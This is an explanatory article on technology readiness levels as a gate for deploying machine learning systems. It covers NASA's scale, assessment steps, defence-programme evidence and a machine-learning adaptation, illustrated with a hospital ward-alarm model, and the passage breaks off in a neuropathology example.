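# Technology readiness levels as a gate for deploying machine learning systems with people

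## What technology readiness levels are and what a deployment gate requires

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 that records what developers have shown a technology can do, and in what environment. NASA devised the scale to judge whether an invention was developed enough for a spacecraft to depend on it. Level 1 means only that a scientific finding has been published, and level 9 means that the finished system has done its job on a real mission. According to *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), experts agree that TRLs are the most common measure of whether a new technology is ready to go into a product.

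Developers of machine learning systems have borrowed the scale. A learned system is software whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. It is especially hard to decide when to move such a system from the laboratory to supervised work with people, and when, if ever, to remove the supervision. Whether a readiness level can settle either decision depends on what the level means.

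### From seven levels to nine

Technology readiness levels grew out of the flight readiness review, the check that engineers make on a vehicle before launch. In 1969, NASA planners wanted a similar review of the technology for future space stations, to establish whether anyone could build one yet (Héder, 2017, *From NASA to EU*). Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, but the formal definitions came in 1989, in a paper by Sadin, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen. By then, NASA had decided to develop some technologies before any mission needed them, and hand-overs from research teams to missions had too often failed. The scale gave research teams and mission teams a common way to describe how far a technology had come.

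In the 1989 scheme, the level required for flight depended on the technology. Electronic circuitry could fly after ground tests in a simulated environment, at level 5, while a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably level 7. John Mankins, also of NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, and the agency was using all nine by 1991. His white paper *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) established their familiar form and gives each level a discussion, an example and a rough indication of cost.

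The US Department of Defense endorsed the scale in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). The European Space Agency and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme later adopted it, as did the international standard ISO 16290 (2013). Héder argues that the scale lost precision as it spread, because the EU applied the level names to fields as different as nanotechnology and computing, mostly without assessment guidelines, and nobody carried over the separate thresholds for different kinds of component.

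### The nine levels

The definitions below are Mankins's, lightly shortened, with one change. Level 7 uses "an operational environment", from NASA's current systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, in place of Mankins's "a space environment". A breadboard is a rough working assembly that resembles the final product in function only. The hypothetical examples follow one machine learning system, a ward-alarm model that uses hospital patients' pulse, breathing and blood pressure to warn nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate within hours.

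| Level | Definition | The ward-alarm model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Physiologists publish the finding that pulse and breathing change hours before many patients collapse. |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | A team proposes a model that would turn those changes into a warning, and tries the idea on synthetic data. |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof of concept for a critical function | A first model, trained on old hospital records, picks out the patients who deteriorated in a second set of records kept out of its training. |
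| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | The model, the code that cleans its inputs and the alarm rule run together on a laboratory computer, using stored records. |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | The same parts, connected to a copy of the hospital's record system, process the worst recorded nights: missing readings, loose sensors, several emergencies at once. |
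| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A complete prototype, screens and alarms included, runs in a simulated ward where nurses respond to it under the same bad conditions. |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | The prototype runs on one working ward, and a nurse checks each warning before anyone acts on it. |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The finished release, with its manuals and staff training, passes its full test programme for the hospitals that will use it. |
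| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | That release has worked through months of ordinary care, and the hospitals have records of the results. |

Mankins's 1995 examples already included software of roughly this kind. He illustrated level 4 with fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth, which engineers would test for flight controls on simulated inputs, and level 9 with an artificial intelligence tool in use in mission control. In *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory presentation, Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) report that NASA dropped software levels from its guide and note that these levels were not standard in the software community. NASA's systems engineering rules, however, still include a software description for every level.

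### Environments and builds

Technology readiness levels are defined mainly by where a test takes place and how much of the eventual system it includes.

In a laboratory environment, engineers show that the principle works and may ignore the conditions of use. For the ward model, this means using stored, tidy records. A relevant environment reproduces the operating conditions most likely to make the technology fail, but need not reproduce every other condition. The Department of Defense asks for "the most important and most stressing aspects of the operational environment" and warns assessors that one or a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough. The operational environment is the real setting in which the finished system will work.

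What counts as a relevant environment depends on the application. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works, so engineers can reach level 6 only by flying a model of it in space. A similar argument applies to a learned system whose success depends on how people react to its outputs. If the ward model is most likely to fail because tired nurses ignore the fourth alarm of the night, a test without nurses omits the stressing condition. People would then have to take part in testing at level 6, before any operational use. NASA's own examples for that level include a precedent, a trial of the Orion spacecraft's suit system in which people wore the suits in a vacuum chamber.

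Terrain relative navigation, which matches a lander's camera images to maps made from orbit, shows how a technology moves through the test environments and how much judgement it takes to tell them apart. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, it took from 1989 to 2021 to climb from level 1 to level 9. It reached level 4 in 2007, when engineers ran the algorithms on data from a sounding rocket after the flight, and level 5 in 2013, with prototype computing hardware in a laboratory. It reached level 6 in 2015, after the prototype had worked in real time aboard a crewed helicopter over many kinds of scene, and level 7 later that year, after it guided two pinpoint landings of a small rocket. The same presentation defines the operational environment of space equipment as space or the planet itself, but the rocket flew on Earth, so the level 7 rating depended on someone judging that a landing on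 Earth was close enough.

A component is one part working on its own. A prototype represents the complete system closely enough for engineers to test it against its requirements, though details may still change. The finished system is exactly what users will receive. In a machine learning system, the trained weights are a component, and so is the code that prepares their inputs. The prototype adds the interface, the connections to other software and the people who act on the outputs. Beauchamp and Frerking cap a component tested in isolation at level 5. Under that rule, a model cannot rise above level 5 on a test-set score alone, however high, and level 4 is the more natural reading if the test set contains only clean records.

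### Locked and adaptive models, supervision and drift

Space hardware mostly stays as its builders made it. Learned systems may not, so a few more terms are necessary.

A locked model has weights that stay fixed between releases. An adaptive model changes after deployment, either because its developers update it periodically or because it keeps learning in use. The terms overlap somewhat, since a model that developers retrain every quarter is locked between releases but adaptive over the year.

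Use is supervised if a person checks each output before it takes effect, and unsupervised otherwise. These terms are unrelated to supervised and unsupervised learning, which are ways of training a model with and without labelled examples. A nurse who reads each warning from the ward model and decides whether to call a doctor is supervising it. If the model pages the emergency team directly, its use is unsupervised even if the nurse watches a screen and can switch it off, because a false alarm takes effect before the nurse can catch it.

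A readiness level covers only the configuration that a team tested, meaning the exact weights, software, settings and human roles. If a hospital ward model reached level 9 with a nurse checking every warning, its performance record is for the model and the nurse together, and there is no record of how the model performs alone.

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in their relation to the outcome, that can alter the model's performance. Here, x is the patient's readings and y is whether the patient deteriorates. If the hospital starts admitting older patients, the distribution of readings, P(x), shifts. If doctors adopt a drug that slows the pulse, the same reading no longer carries the same risk, so P(y|x) shifts. Locking the model's weights does not prevent either shift.

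The original scale made little provision for changes in a system's environment. Mankins treated level 9 as the end of the last bug-fixing and suggested a cut-off of about 30 days after launch. A model used on a hospital ward for 30 days in June has not yet been tested by a winter influenza season. Héder points out that space is an essentially unchanging environment, while the environment of information technology changes, and gives the example of SHA-1, a once-trusted method of producing digital fingerprints of files. By 2015, computing had become so cheap that an attack on SHA-1 once out of reach even for well-funded nations cost around $100,000, although SHA-1 itself had not changed. Héder concludes that a level for information technology is meaningful only with a named environment and a date.

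### Maturity, safety and permission

A technology readiness level describes how mature a technology is. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, describes a level, at its most basic, as "a description of the performance history" of a system or part. People nevertheless tend to infer more from a high level, in particular that the technology is safe enough or that someone has approved its use.

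Judging whether a system is safe requires a limit on acceptable harm, and the level definitions don't include one. NASA's success criterion for level 6 is documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions. A team that predicts its ward model will miss one in five deteriorations, and then documents that rate in testing, has met the criterion. Beauchamp and Frerking also expect a technology at level 6 to show the performance its customer requires, so a safety limit can apply if someone writes it into the requirements. The Department of Defense says that levels "are not a measure of design validity".

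NASA relies on a separate certification called human-rating, rather than on readiness levels, to protect astronauts. It covers systems that people will fly in or wear. A human-rated system must, among other things, control hazards with enough certainty for engineers to consider it safe for human operations. NASA's standards allow at most a 1 in 500 probability of losing the crew for ascent or descent. An agency spokesman told Spaceflight Now that NASA avoided calling a commercial craft simply "human-rated" because the certification applied to a specific mission, and people might think the craft was safe to fly to the Moon or Mars.

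The institutions that first used the scale as a gate did so mostly to protect budgets. Congress's auditors recommended it to the defence department in 1999 because weapons programmes that took in immature technology ran late and over budget. Safety had some place in the scale's origins, since Héder finds several allusions to the 1986 Challenger disaster in the 1989 paper. But there is no particular reason to think that a threshold chosen to protect a budget is the right one for protecting a patient.

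Permission must come from a person or body with authority, who may refuse a mature and safe system for other reasons, such as staff finding it impractical. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that technologies at high readiness levels could still prove impractical for the troops meant to use them. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, treats technology readiness as one of five readiness areas in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). The other four are manufacturing, committed buyers, a funded requirement, and users who are willing and able to adopt the technology. The Department of Defense has also adopted a separate scale of human readiness levels, and its *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) acknowledges that the department had never had a comparable measure for the human side.

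### What a gate needs

A gate is a decision point that a project may pass only if specified evidence exists. NASA (2013) uses the word for its key decision points, where a named official, the Decision Authority, approves or refuses a project's move to the next phase. A technology readiness level can be part of that evidence once an assessment team has reviewed the tests and assigned the level, but the level alone is not a gate.

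A gate for deploying a system with people must apply to one specific configuration. If a hospital has three versions of "the ward model", it must specify which one is being assessed. That version must be tested in a named environment against a threshold set before the results come in. The 1989 practice of asking more of engines than of circuits still looks sensible here, and a model that sorts appointment letters plainly should not face the same bar as one that doses insulin. A particular person or body must make the decision and answer for it. Finally, the process is a gate only if failure keeps the system out of use, sends it back for more work, or removes it from the ward.

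American defence law has a technology readiness gate at Milestone B, when a major weapons programme enters engineering and manufacturing development. The 2023 Department of Defense guidebook quotes the rule then in force, which required the responsible official to certify that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment" before approving the programme. Congress rewrote the section in December 2024. Under the current U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official must confirm only that the decision took the demonstration into account as one of fifteen factors. On a plain reading, an official may now approve a programme despite a weak demonstration if other factors outweigh it, whereas the old text required a waiver for critical national security objectives.

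The gate still applies to a specific programme or subprogramme, a designated official still makes the decision and must sign a written record, and the approval can still lapse. A programme manager who learns of a change that alters the substantive basis of the decision must notify the official immediately, and the official may then rescind the decision.

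## How an assessment assigns a level and opens a gate

A readiness level means little until someone has specified what the technology has to do. A technology qualified for Earth orbit may not be ready for the surface of Mars, and NASA's engineers did not always state which requirements they had in mind when they assigned levels. Beauchamp and Frerking also list complaints that developers overestimated the readiness of their own work, that flight projects were too cautious, and that ratings varied between NASA centres and between the boards that reviewed proposals. GAO criticised NASA for identifying and assessing critical technologies too subjectively. NASA responded in 2020 with a best practices guide that divides a technology readiness assessment into five steps.

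The guide does not cover software, so a hospital that applied it to the ward-alarm model would be using NASA's logic rather than following a NASA procedure. Most of that logic transfers fairly well.

### The five steps

The developer and the customer first agree on requirements for performance, environment and lifetime. For the ward model, they would have to settle what share of deteriorations it must catch, how many false alarms a nurse can handle in a shift, which wards will use it, and how long each release will stay in service. Requirements become more specific as a technology advances. At low levels a generic class of mission is enough, at middle levels engineers work to an example mission, and from level 6 they need the requirements of one particular mission. By analogy, a model might reach level 3 for hospital patients in general, but level 6 only for one particular kind of ward.

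Next, the team separates new technology from what NASA calls standard engineering. Engineers may treat even a new design as standard if it stays within the bounds of designs that have worked in space-like environments, or if a well-validated analysis covers it, as one often does for structures and circuit layouts. The team assigns levels only to the new technology, because it carries the greatest risk of unforeseen problems. In the ward system, the screens and network connections are probably standard, but the trained weights count as new technology because no analysis predicts a model's errors on an unfamiliar ward as reliably as engineers can predict the load that breaks a bracket.

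In the third step, the team decides how much of the system to assemble for the test. NASA generally advises testing at the lowest level of integration possible, because this is cheaper. The team may test a part alone if its interfaces are standard engineering and analysis shows that the part will meet the requirements of the larger assembly. If an interface is new, or the assembly could behave in ways that none of its parts does alone (emergent behaviour), the team has to test the assembly.

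The team then assesses each new element against a list of questions about the agreement with the customer, the analysis, the tests and the documents produced. The list for level 3 has ten questions, including what operating environments are likely and whether the predicted performance supports the proof of concept. An element passes only if every answer is positive and rests on objective evidence. Once the review board has settled on a level, it should also go through the questions for the next level. The questions that the developers cannot yet answer become the plan for further work.

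The last step combines the results by a weakest-link rule. If the new elements of a system have levels L1, L2, ..., Ln, then

system level ≤ min(L1, L2, ..., Ln).

Suppose the ward model is at level 5, but the code that cleans its inputs is only at level 3. The system is then at level 3 at most. Averaging the two would put the system at level 4 and hide the fact that nobody has tested the cleaning code.

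The step from level 5 to level 6 has its own conditions, because of the cap on parts tested in isolation. A system reaches level 6 if the team demonstrates it in a test of the whole system. An easier route replaces this test with analysis. Every new part must have reached level 5 against the system's requirements, and the analysis must show that all the interfaces are standard and that no new behaviour emerges at system level. This is consistent with the weakest-link rule, even though the system ends up one level above its parts, because level 5 is the highest level a part can reach by itself.

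Testing a learned system without the people it works with is hard to justify. When a nurse responds to a warning and treats the patient, the treatment changes the readings the model receives next. A test of the model alone cannot show this effect, and it is hard to see how analysis could rule it out beforehand. NASA's condition on emergent behaviour is therefore a second reason to include people in the test for level 6, in addition to the concern that tired nurses may ignore alarms.

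### Terrain relative navigation, step by step

NASA's worked example is terrain relative navigation, the camera-and-map system for landing on Mars. The table follows Beauchamp and Frerking's history and adds what the engineers could compare each result with.

| Level | Year | What the engineers did | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1989 | Explored pinpoint landing in a study for a Mars sample-return mission | Nothing yet |
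| 2 | 2004 | Formulated the concept and proposed it for a NASA technology mission | Desired performance at many bodies in the solar system |
| 3 | 2005 | Matched features in descent images to images from Mars orbit | Analysis of whether the matching could work on board |
| 4 | 2007 | Ran the algorithms on images and motion data from a rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing | Ground-truth data from the flight, and predictions based on planetary and simulated images |
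| 5 | 2013 | Ran a real-time version on prototype hardware with a commercial camera and motion sensor | The processing time that a Mars landing allows, and predicted performance at Mars distances |
| 6 | 2015 | Flew the prototype on a crewed helicopter over many kinds of scene | The planned Mars 2020 landing, through extensive simulation |
| 7 | 2015 | Let the prototype guide a small rocket through two pinpoint landings | The intended landing points |
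| 8 | 2020 | Built the flight version, put it through environmental tests and another helicopter trial, and tested it with the spacecraft | Simulation results and the full verification programme |
| 9 | 2021 | Used it in the final descent of the Mars 2020 rover | The landing itself |

The requirements narrowed from many bodies in the solar system to Mars, and then to one mission. No test before 2021 took place on Mars, so the engineers needed these specific requirements to judge from the results how the system would perform there. In 2013 they could test only over short distances in a laboratory. They knew how quickly the computer had to produce a position during a real descent, so they could check its speed directly. They also had a prediction of accuracy at Mars distances, which they could use to scale the short-range results.

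The engineers also waited until level 7 to let the system steer a vehicle, after running it first on recorded data and then in real time. Developers of a learned system could follow a similar order, with a middle stage in which the system runs on live data but its output influences nothing. Their task is harder in one respect, because nurses and patients may well respond to a warning, whereas the ground does not change when a lander photographs it.

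### Judgement in the ratings

In *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) studied how assessments work in practice through semi-structured interviews at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They chose these seven organisations to cover a variety of industries, and the organisations had from less than two to more than eight years' experience with the scale. The interviewees were directly responsible for judging maturity and worked on hardware, even at Google. The researchers also collected company and industry guidelines. They sorted the evidence into 15 challenges, of which seven were about the complexity of systems, six about planning and review, and two about the validity of the ratings. A study of this kind can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is.

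Both validity problems affect how reliable the level itself is, and one of them is subjectivity. The person who knows a technology best is often its developer, who may be optimistic, competing for money, or wanting to avoid scrutiny. An engineering manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than everyone else does. A BP executive doubted that three colleagues on the same project would agree on the levels for all its equipment.

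The other problem is imprecise wording. The definitions use words such as "demonstration", "validation" and "proven" without specifying whether a test should represent ordinary use or the worst case, or what to conclude when some tests succeed and others fail. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which one engineer wanted a physical test and another thought a simulation would be enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale. For a learned system, the same ambiguity could change the assessed level by several steps, because "validation" in machine learning often means only a score on held-out data.

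Choosing what to assess involves judgement too. Some oil and gas companies rate every component, and one consultant described spreadsheets that listed every nut and bolt. Raytheon rates only critical technology elements, which is much less work, but the team then doesn't assess anything it wrongly considers routine. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines a critical technology as one that is new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs in order to meet its requirements within cost and schedule. By that definition, an established model becomes a critical technology again when a hospital starts using it on a different group of patients. NASA's rule for reused systems is based on similar reasoning.

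Interviewees were also dissatisfied with the weakest-link rule, though a Raytheon director liked that it directs a manager's attention to the least mature parts. An engineering manager at BP pointed out that one untested valve at level 3 would put a whole blowout preventer (the device that seals a well in an emergency) at level 3, although a quick test in a pressure chamber could raise the valve to level 5. The rule shows where a system is weakest but not how much work it will take to fix the weakness. Some researchers have proposed using a system readiness level instead, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the maturity of the components and their interfaces. John Deere tried it and gave up because the mathematics did not work out. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that one number can usefully describe a complex system.

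None of this is a problem if the rating only helps engineers plan, but it matters more when money or permission depends on the result. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) gives the example of the Airborne Laser, an American programme to shoot down missiles with a laser aboard a converted Boeing 747. The programme office had rated its technology for managing the high-power beam as fully mature. The equipment got no worse, but the office lowered the rating when the definition was applied more strictly, because nobody had demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment.

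Independent review is the usual remedy. NASA encourages it, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory has trained reviewers across its engineering divisions, although projects at low levels may still assess themselves. An earlier Department of Defense rule required a team of independent experts to formally assess every acquisition programme at two of its milestones. Outside reviewers can disagree with a programme's own verdict, as happened with WIN-T, a battlefield communications network. The Army concluded that tests had demonstrated all of its critical technologies in a relevant environment. The Pentagon's director of defence research disagreed about two of them, and the programme office had to update its data.

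### From a level to a gate

NASA ties a readiness level to a decision at the preliminary design review, where a project has to show that its design can meet the requirements before detailed design begins. New technology should have reached level 6 by then. After the review, it follows the same path as any other new design, through an engineering unit, qualification tests and a flight unit. For terrain relative navigation, the evidence for level 6 was the helicopter trial and the review of the preliminary design for Mars 2020.

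American defence programmes pass three milestones. Olechowski and colleagues give the expected technology readiness levels as 4 at Milestone A, before technology development; 6 at Milestone B, before full development of the system; and 7 at Milestone C, before production. Milestone B is the most important because the Department of Defense then commits large sums and formally starts the programme.

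GAO has long argued for a stricter standard. In *Best Practices* (1999), it recommended that a technology reach level 7 before the department commits to developing and producing a weapon. The department broadly agreed, but its policy at the time of the 2007 report still required only demonstration in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. The choice between the two levels depends on how much risk the customer should accept, which the level definitions don't specify.

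Reaching the required level does not oblige anyone to open the gate. Ford's engineers brought a night vision system for a Jaguar car to level 8, and the vehicle team still rejected it because it cost too much. When a technology falls short of the required level, GAO advises managers to choose a more mature alternative, to discuss easier requirements with the user, or to keep developing the technology. Easing requirements deserves some suspicion where people's safety is concerned, because if a hospital lowers the share of deteriorations that its ward model must catch, the model may pass without having improved.

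Managers can also let the project through anyway by granting an exception, called a waiver or, at some companies, a dispensation. Olechowski and colleagues found no common method for granting one. At BP, 15 people have to sign the report, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. In the defence department, the official responsible for the milestone decides based on the project manager's plan to reduce the risk, which may include relaxing requirements or substituting another technology. The other six organisations in the study had no formal procedure, even though technologies often fell short at a decision point.

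A waiver can be reasonable if the project has a good fallback, or if the immature part is as easy to test as BP's valve. But a waiver with no named signatory, no reasons and no conditions leaves nobody responsible for the risk. If managers grant most requests, the gate has little effect.

The defence department's gate had little effect on many programmes. In 2007, GAO had data on technology maturity at the start of development for 37 programmes. Only 16% of them had brought all their critical technologies to level 7 before development started, and only 32% met the department's own, lower standard. Among the programmes with data at the production decision, a third still had technologies below GAO's standard. In 2008, GAO reported that 42 of the 44 critical technologies in the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 weapon systems and a network, were immature. The programme had by then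 spent $12 billion over five years. The department cancelled it in 2011.

### Does gating work?

The case for gating rests largely on GAO's own studies. In the 1999 study, auditors looked at 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their targets for cost, schedule and performance. Those that started with technologies at level 5 or below had serious overruns. An anti-tank munition whose key technologies started at levels 2 and 3 went 88% over its cost estimate and 62% over schedule. The Comanche helicopter, with technologies at levels 3 and 5, went 101% over its cost estimate and 120% over schedule.

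The design of this study was weak. GAO deliberately chose successful companies and included programmes with and without known problems. Managers assigned the levels after they knew the outcomes. All the commercial technologies were in the successful group, so any other advantage that Ford and Hughes had over the Pentagon would also have looked like an effect of maturity. GAO notes that changes to the scope, funding and pace of the Comanche programme contributed to its overruns.

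The most quoted figures come from the 2007 report. Olechowski and colleagues summarise it as a study of 62 programmes in which those at level 7 or higher finished practically on time and on budget, while the rest had 32% growth in development cost and 20 months' delay. However, the report had the starting maturity of only 37 of the 62 programmes. If 16% of those started with mature technology, the finding that mature programmes do well depends on about six programmes at most. The headline percentages also give expensive programmes more weight, but the report gives the simple averages in a footnote.

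| Outcome | Mature at start | Immature at start |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in development cost, weighted by programme cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Growth in cost per unit, weighted by programme cost | under 1% | 30% |
| Growth in cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |

The gap in development cost is large either way, but the gap in unit cost mostly disappears once every programme counts equally. Development costs grew by about 8.4% in programmes that met the department's lower standard, closer to the mature group's figure than to the immature group's. This suggests that most of the benefit may already come at level 6, though the number of programmes is too small to be sure. GAO reported similar results in the previous year's assessment of 52 programmes, with growth of 4.8% for mature programmes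 and 34.9% for immature ones. But weapon programmes last for many years, so the two assessments probably share much of their data.

The ratings are uncertain. Programme offices supplied them, and GAO did not check most of them. GAO also counted satellite technologies at level 6 as fully mature, because testing them in space is difficult.

Several other differences between programmes could produce the same pattern. GAO counted a programme as mature only if all its critical technologies were mature. A programme with two critical technologies can meet that condition far more easily than one with 44, so the mature group probably contained simpler projects, which tend to overrun less anyway. A military customer that insists on unprecedented performance is also likely to get both immature technology and an expensive programme. Managers who are disciplined enough to wait for a technology to mature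 may manage the rest of the programme with more discipline too.

The measurement also favours mature programmes because GAO measured growth from the first full estimate, which programmes generally make at around Milestone B. If a team spends ten years maturing a technology before that point, none of those years count as delay. Ford needed about ten years to bring its voice controls to level 8, and Hughes needed more than ten for its solar cells. The comparison of overruns also leaves out the cost of this early work, so it does not test whether maturing a technology early is cheaper. It may well be, and GAO cites industry experts who estimate that fixing a problem before product development saves ten times as much as fixing it afterwards.

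Later studies that used more statistics found weaker effects. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, analysed 32 weapon systems and found that mature technology went with smaller delays and lower growth in unit cost. They grouped the systems by maturity and fitted curves that explained up to 99% of the variation, a fit so close that it more likely describes group averages than individual programmes. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), which covered 37 weapon systems according to Olechowski and colleagues, found that following GAO's standard for technology maturity affected schedules but not costs. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. In the dissertation behind that study,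 Katz found no evidence that the department's own maturity standard, which is lower than GAO's, affected cost or schedule, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

In *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*, Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011) examined whether programmes that carry out formal assessments do better. They found no significant correlation with either system quality or programme performance, according to Olechowski and colleagues. Azizian used 11 interviews to prepare a survey about how far programmes carried out assessments and met their goals, so the study relied on what respondents reported rather than on audited accounts.

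This result is compatible with GAO's, because GAO compared programmes by how mature their technology was, while Azizian and colleagues compared them by whether they had assessed it properly. An assessment does not itself mature a technology, so a team that carefully assesses its technology at level 4 and then receives a waiver has the same immature technology as a team that never assessed it. Assessments probably help only where a poor result changes the decision, and judging by the 2007 figures, poor results often did not change decisions at the Pentagon.

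Starting with mature technology probably reduces delays. The effect on cost is less certain, and the size of either effect is unknown. All of this evidence concerns how well programmes were run, mostly their budgets and schedules. Azizian and colleagues also asked about system quality, customer satisfaction and productivity, but none of the studies compared injuries or deaths at different readiness levels.

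## How the scale has been rewritten for machine learning

NASA's best practices guide leaves out software because, as Beauchamp and Frerking note, readiness levels were not standard in the software community. Another reason may be that much of what the guide requires is physical. By level 6, engineers must have a prototype whose shape and fit represent the final product, and must show by test that it resists whatever would eventually wear it out. Model weights have no shape and do not wear out, and lifetime tests designed for parts that degrade would not reveal drift.

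Assessors can still rate software as part of a larger machine. Terrain relative navigation, the guide's complete worked example, consists largely of algorithms, and engineers rated it together with its camera and computer. But the guide does not define each level for standalone software, which is what many machine learning teams deliver.

### Ten levels for machine learning

In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) rewrote every level for machine learning. The group included researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Spotify, Nvidia and Unity. They thought that machine learning teams rushed models into use after testing them on a few tidy datasets, but that NASA's full process would be excessive outside spaceflight. Their scale keeps the weakest-link rule and adds a level 0 for pure theory. Levels 0 to 2 are research, 3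 to 5 are prototyping, 6 to 8 are product development, and 9 is deployment.

| Level | Data | What a project must show at the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 First principles | None required, though the team considers what it could obtain | Sound mathematics, hypotheses and a research plan |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | A sample, real or synthetic | Rigorous small experiments, whether or not the results are good |
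| 2 Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Reproducible support for the earlier research claims |
| 3 System development | As at level 2, with some subsets reserved for testing | Well-tested prototype code, and version control for models and data |
| 4 Proof of concept | Real, representative data from the intended use | Usefulness in at least one practical application, on several datasets |
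| 5 Capability | As at level 4, but available to more engineers | All research requirements met, and product requirements drafted |
| 6 Application development | Inputs designed to fool the model, harmless rewordings or alterations, and data from new sources | Product-quality code and compliance with regulations |
| 7 Integration | Test suites for the whole pipeline, with rules for obtaining and using data | Sound data pipelines and tests |
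| 8 Mission-ready | Automatic logs of incoming data and model performance | Evidence for every technical and product requirement |
| 9 Deployment | Continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs | Continued good performance, at regular reviews |

The data requirement changes most at level 4. Until then a team can work with simulations, but a proof of concept needs real data from the intended use, even if the team has checked that its synthetic data match the real data statistically. The measures of success should also change, from general scores to things that users notice. The ward-alarm team might replace overall accuracy with the number of false alarms among the ten most urgent warnings in a shift.

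The review panel grows with the project. At level 0 it is one person, such as a doctoral supervisor, and at level 1 it consists of fellow researchers. Engineers join at level 3, and product managers usually join at level 4. Leaving level 5 is meant to be difficult, because the organisation then commits money to a product and the research team has to share its knowledge with people who did not build the model. At level 7, Lavin and colleagues want applied AI engineers to work alongside infrastructure engineers, since software engineers alone may miss the assumptions hidden in a model. The panel at level 8 represents everyone with a stake in the system and decides whether to deploy it. A hospital would have to decide whether that includes patients. The level definitions do not require a reviewer from outside the organisation, so the optimism that Olechowski and colleagues found among developers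 could go uncorrected through all ten reviews.

Few projects begin at level 0. A team that adopts an off-the-shelf object recogniser could start at level 3, but it may not skip any level after that. If the team changes a component after deployment, that component goes back to level 7 or lower. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies more commonly take a pretrained model, adjust it on their own data and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

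In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) align Lavin's scale with NASA's and put Lavin's levels one step lower for the same evidence through most of the range. Validation on real data in a relevant environment earns level 5 on NASA's scale and level 4 on Lavin's, and the two scales coincide again only at levels 8 and 9. A contract that requires a "level 5" model therefore has to specify the scale.

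### Cards, reference tests and gradual release

Each project has a TRL card, which the team starts when the project leaves level 0 and updates as it advances. The card lists owners, reviewers, and the versions of the code, model and data. It also records knowledge that developers tend not to write down, such as modelling assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases that the model handles badly. Every review includes an ethics checklist.

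Behind the card is a list of requirements, each with a risk score:

risk = p(failure) × value,

where the value of a component is a whole number from 1 to 10. If the ward team sees a 20% chance that the hospital's record system will change its format unannounced, and gives the input code a value of 9, the score is 1.8. This is a reasonable way to order engineering work but a poor measure of danger, because the most valuable component counts only ten times as much as the least valuable. A 1% chance of a failure that could kill a patient scores at most 0.1. A 50% chance of losing a decorative chart with a value of 1 scores 0.5.

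At level 7, the team defines a "golden dataset", a fixed reference set for measuring the current model and every successor. Since an average can hide failure in a small group, the team also tests critical scenarios and separate slices of the data. For the ward model, a critical scenario might be three patients deteriorating at once, and a slice might be patients over 85. Metamorphic tests check whether outputs relate to each other as they should, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. For instance, listing the same patients in a different order should not change anyone's warning. Other tests check the data directly for faults, so the team doesn't have to wait for the model's score to fall.

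Gradual release comes at level 8. In shadow testing, or silent evaluation, the model runs on live data while its outputs stay hidden from anyone who could act on them. Canary testing gives a new version to a small share of users first, and an A/B test compares two versions on different groups of users. In a blue/green deployment, engineers keep the old version ready beside the new one so they can switch back quickly.

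A shadow test should not affect any patient's care, but a canary or A/B test shows outputs to real users. Lavin and colleagues list all these methods under level 8, which ends with the decision to deploy. On a literal reading, a hospital could let the ward model influence care before the full panel had decided whether to deploy it. In one of the paper's own projects, which identifies meteors in night-sky footage, members of the public could view and check the model's detections even earlier, at level 5. That was harmless with meteors, but a medical team would need a separate decision before anyone acted on an output.

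### A neuropathology tool on the scale

The fullest medical example is a tool that helps pathologists look for cancer in images of brain tissue. It began as mathematical research at levels 0 and 1, when researchers studied how a model arranges unlabelled data in a curved, or hyperbolic, space and found that the arrangement reflected hidden hierarchies in the data. At level 2, they generated synthetic data with known features and used the arrangement to pick out abnormal images. This worked well enough to justify a prototype.

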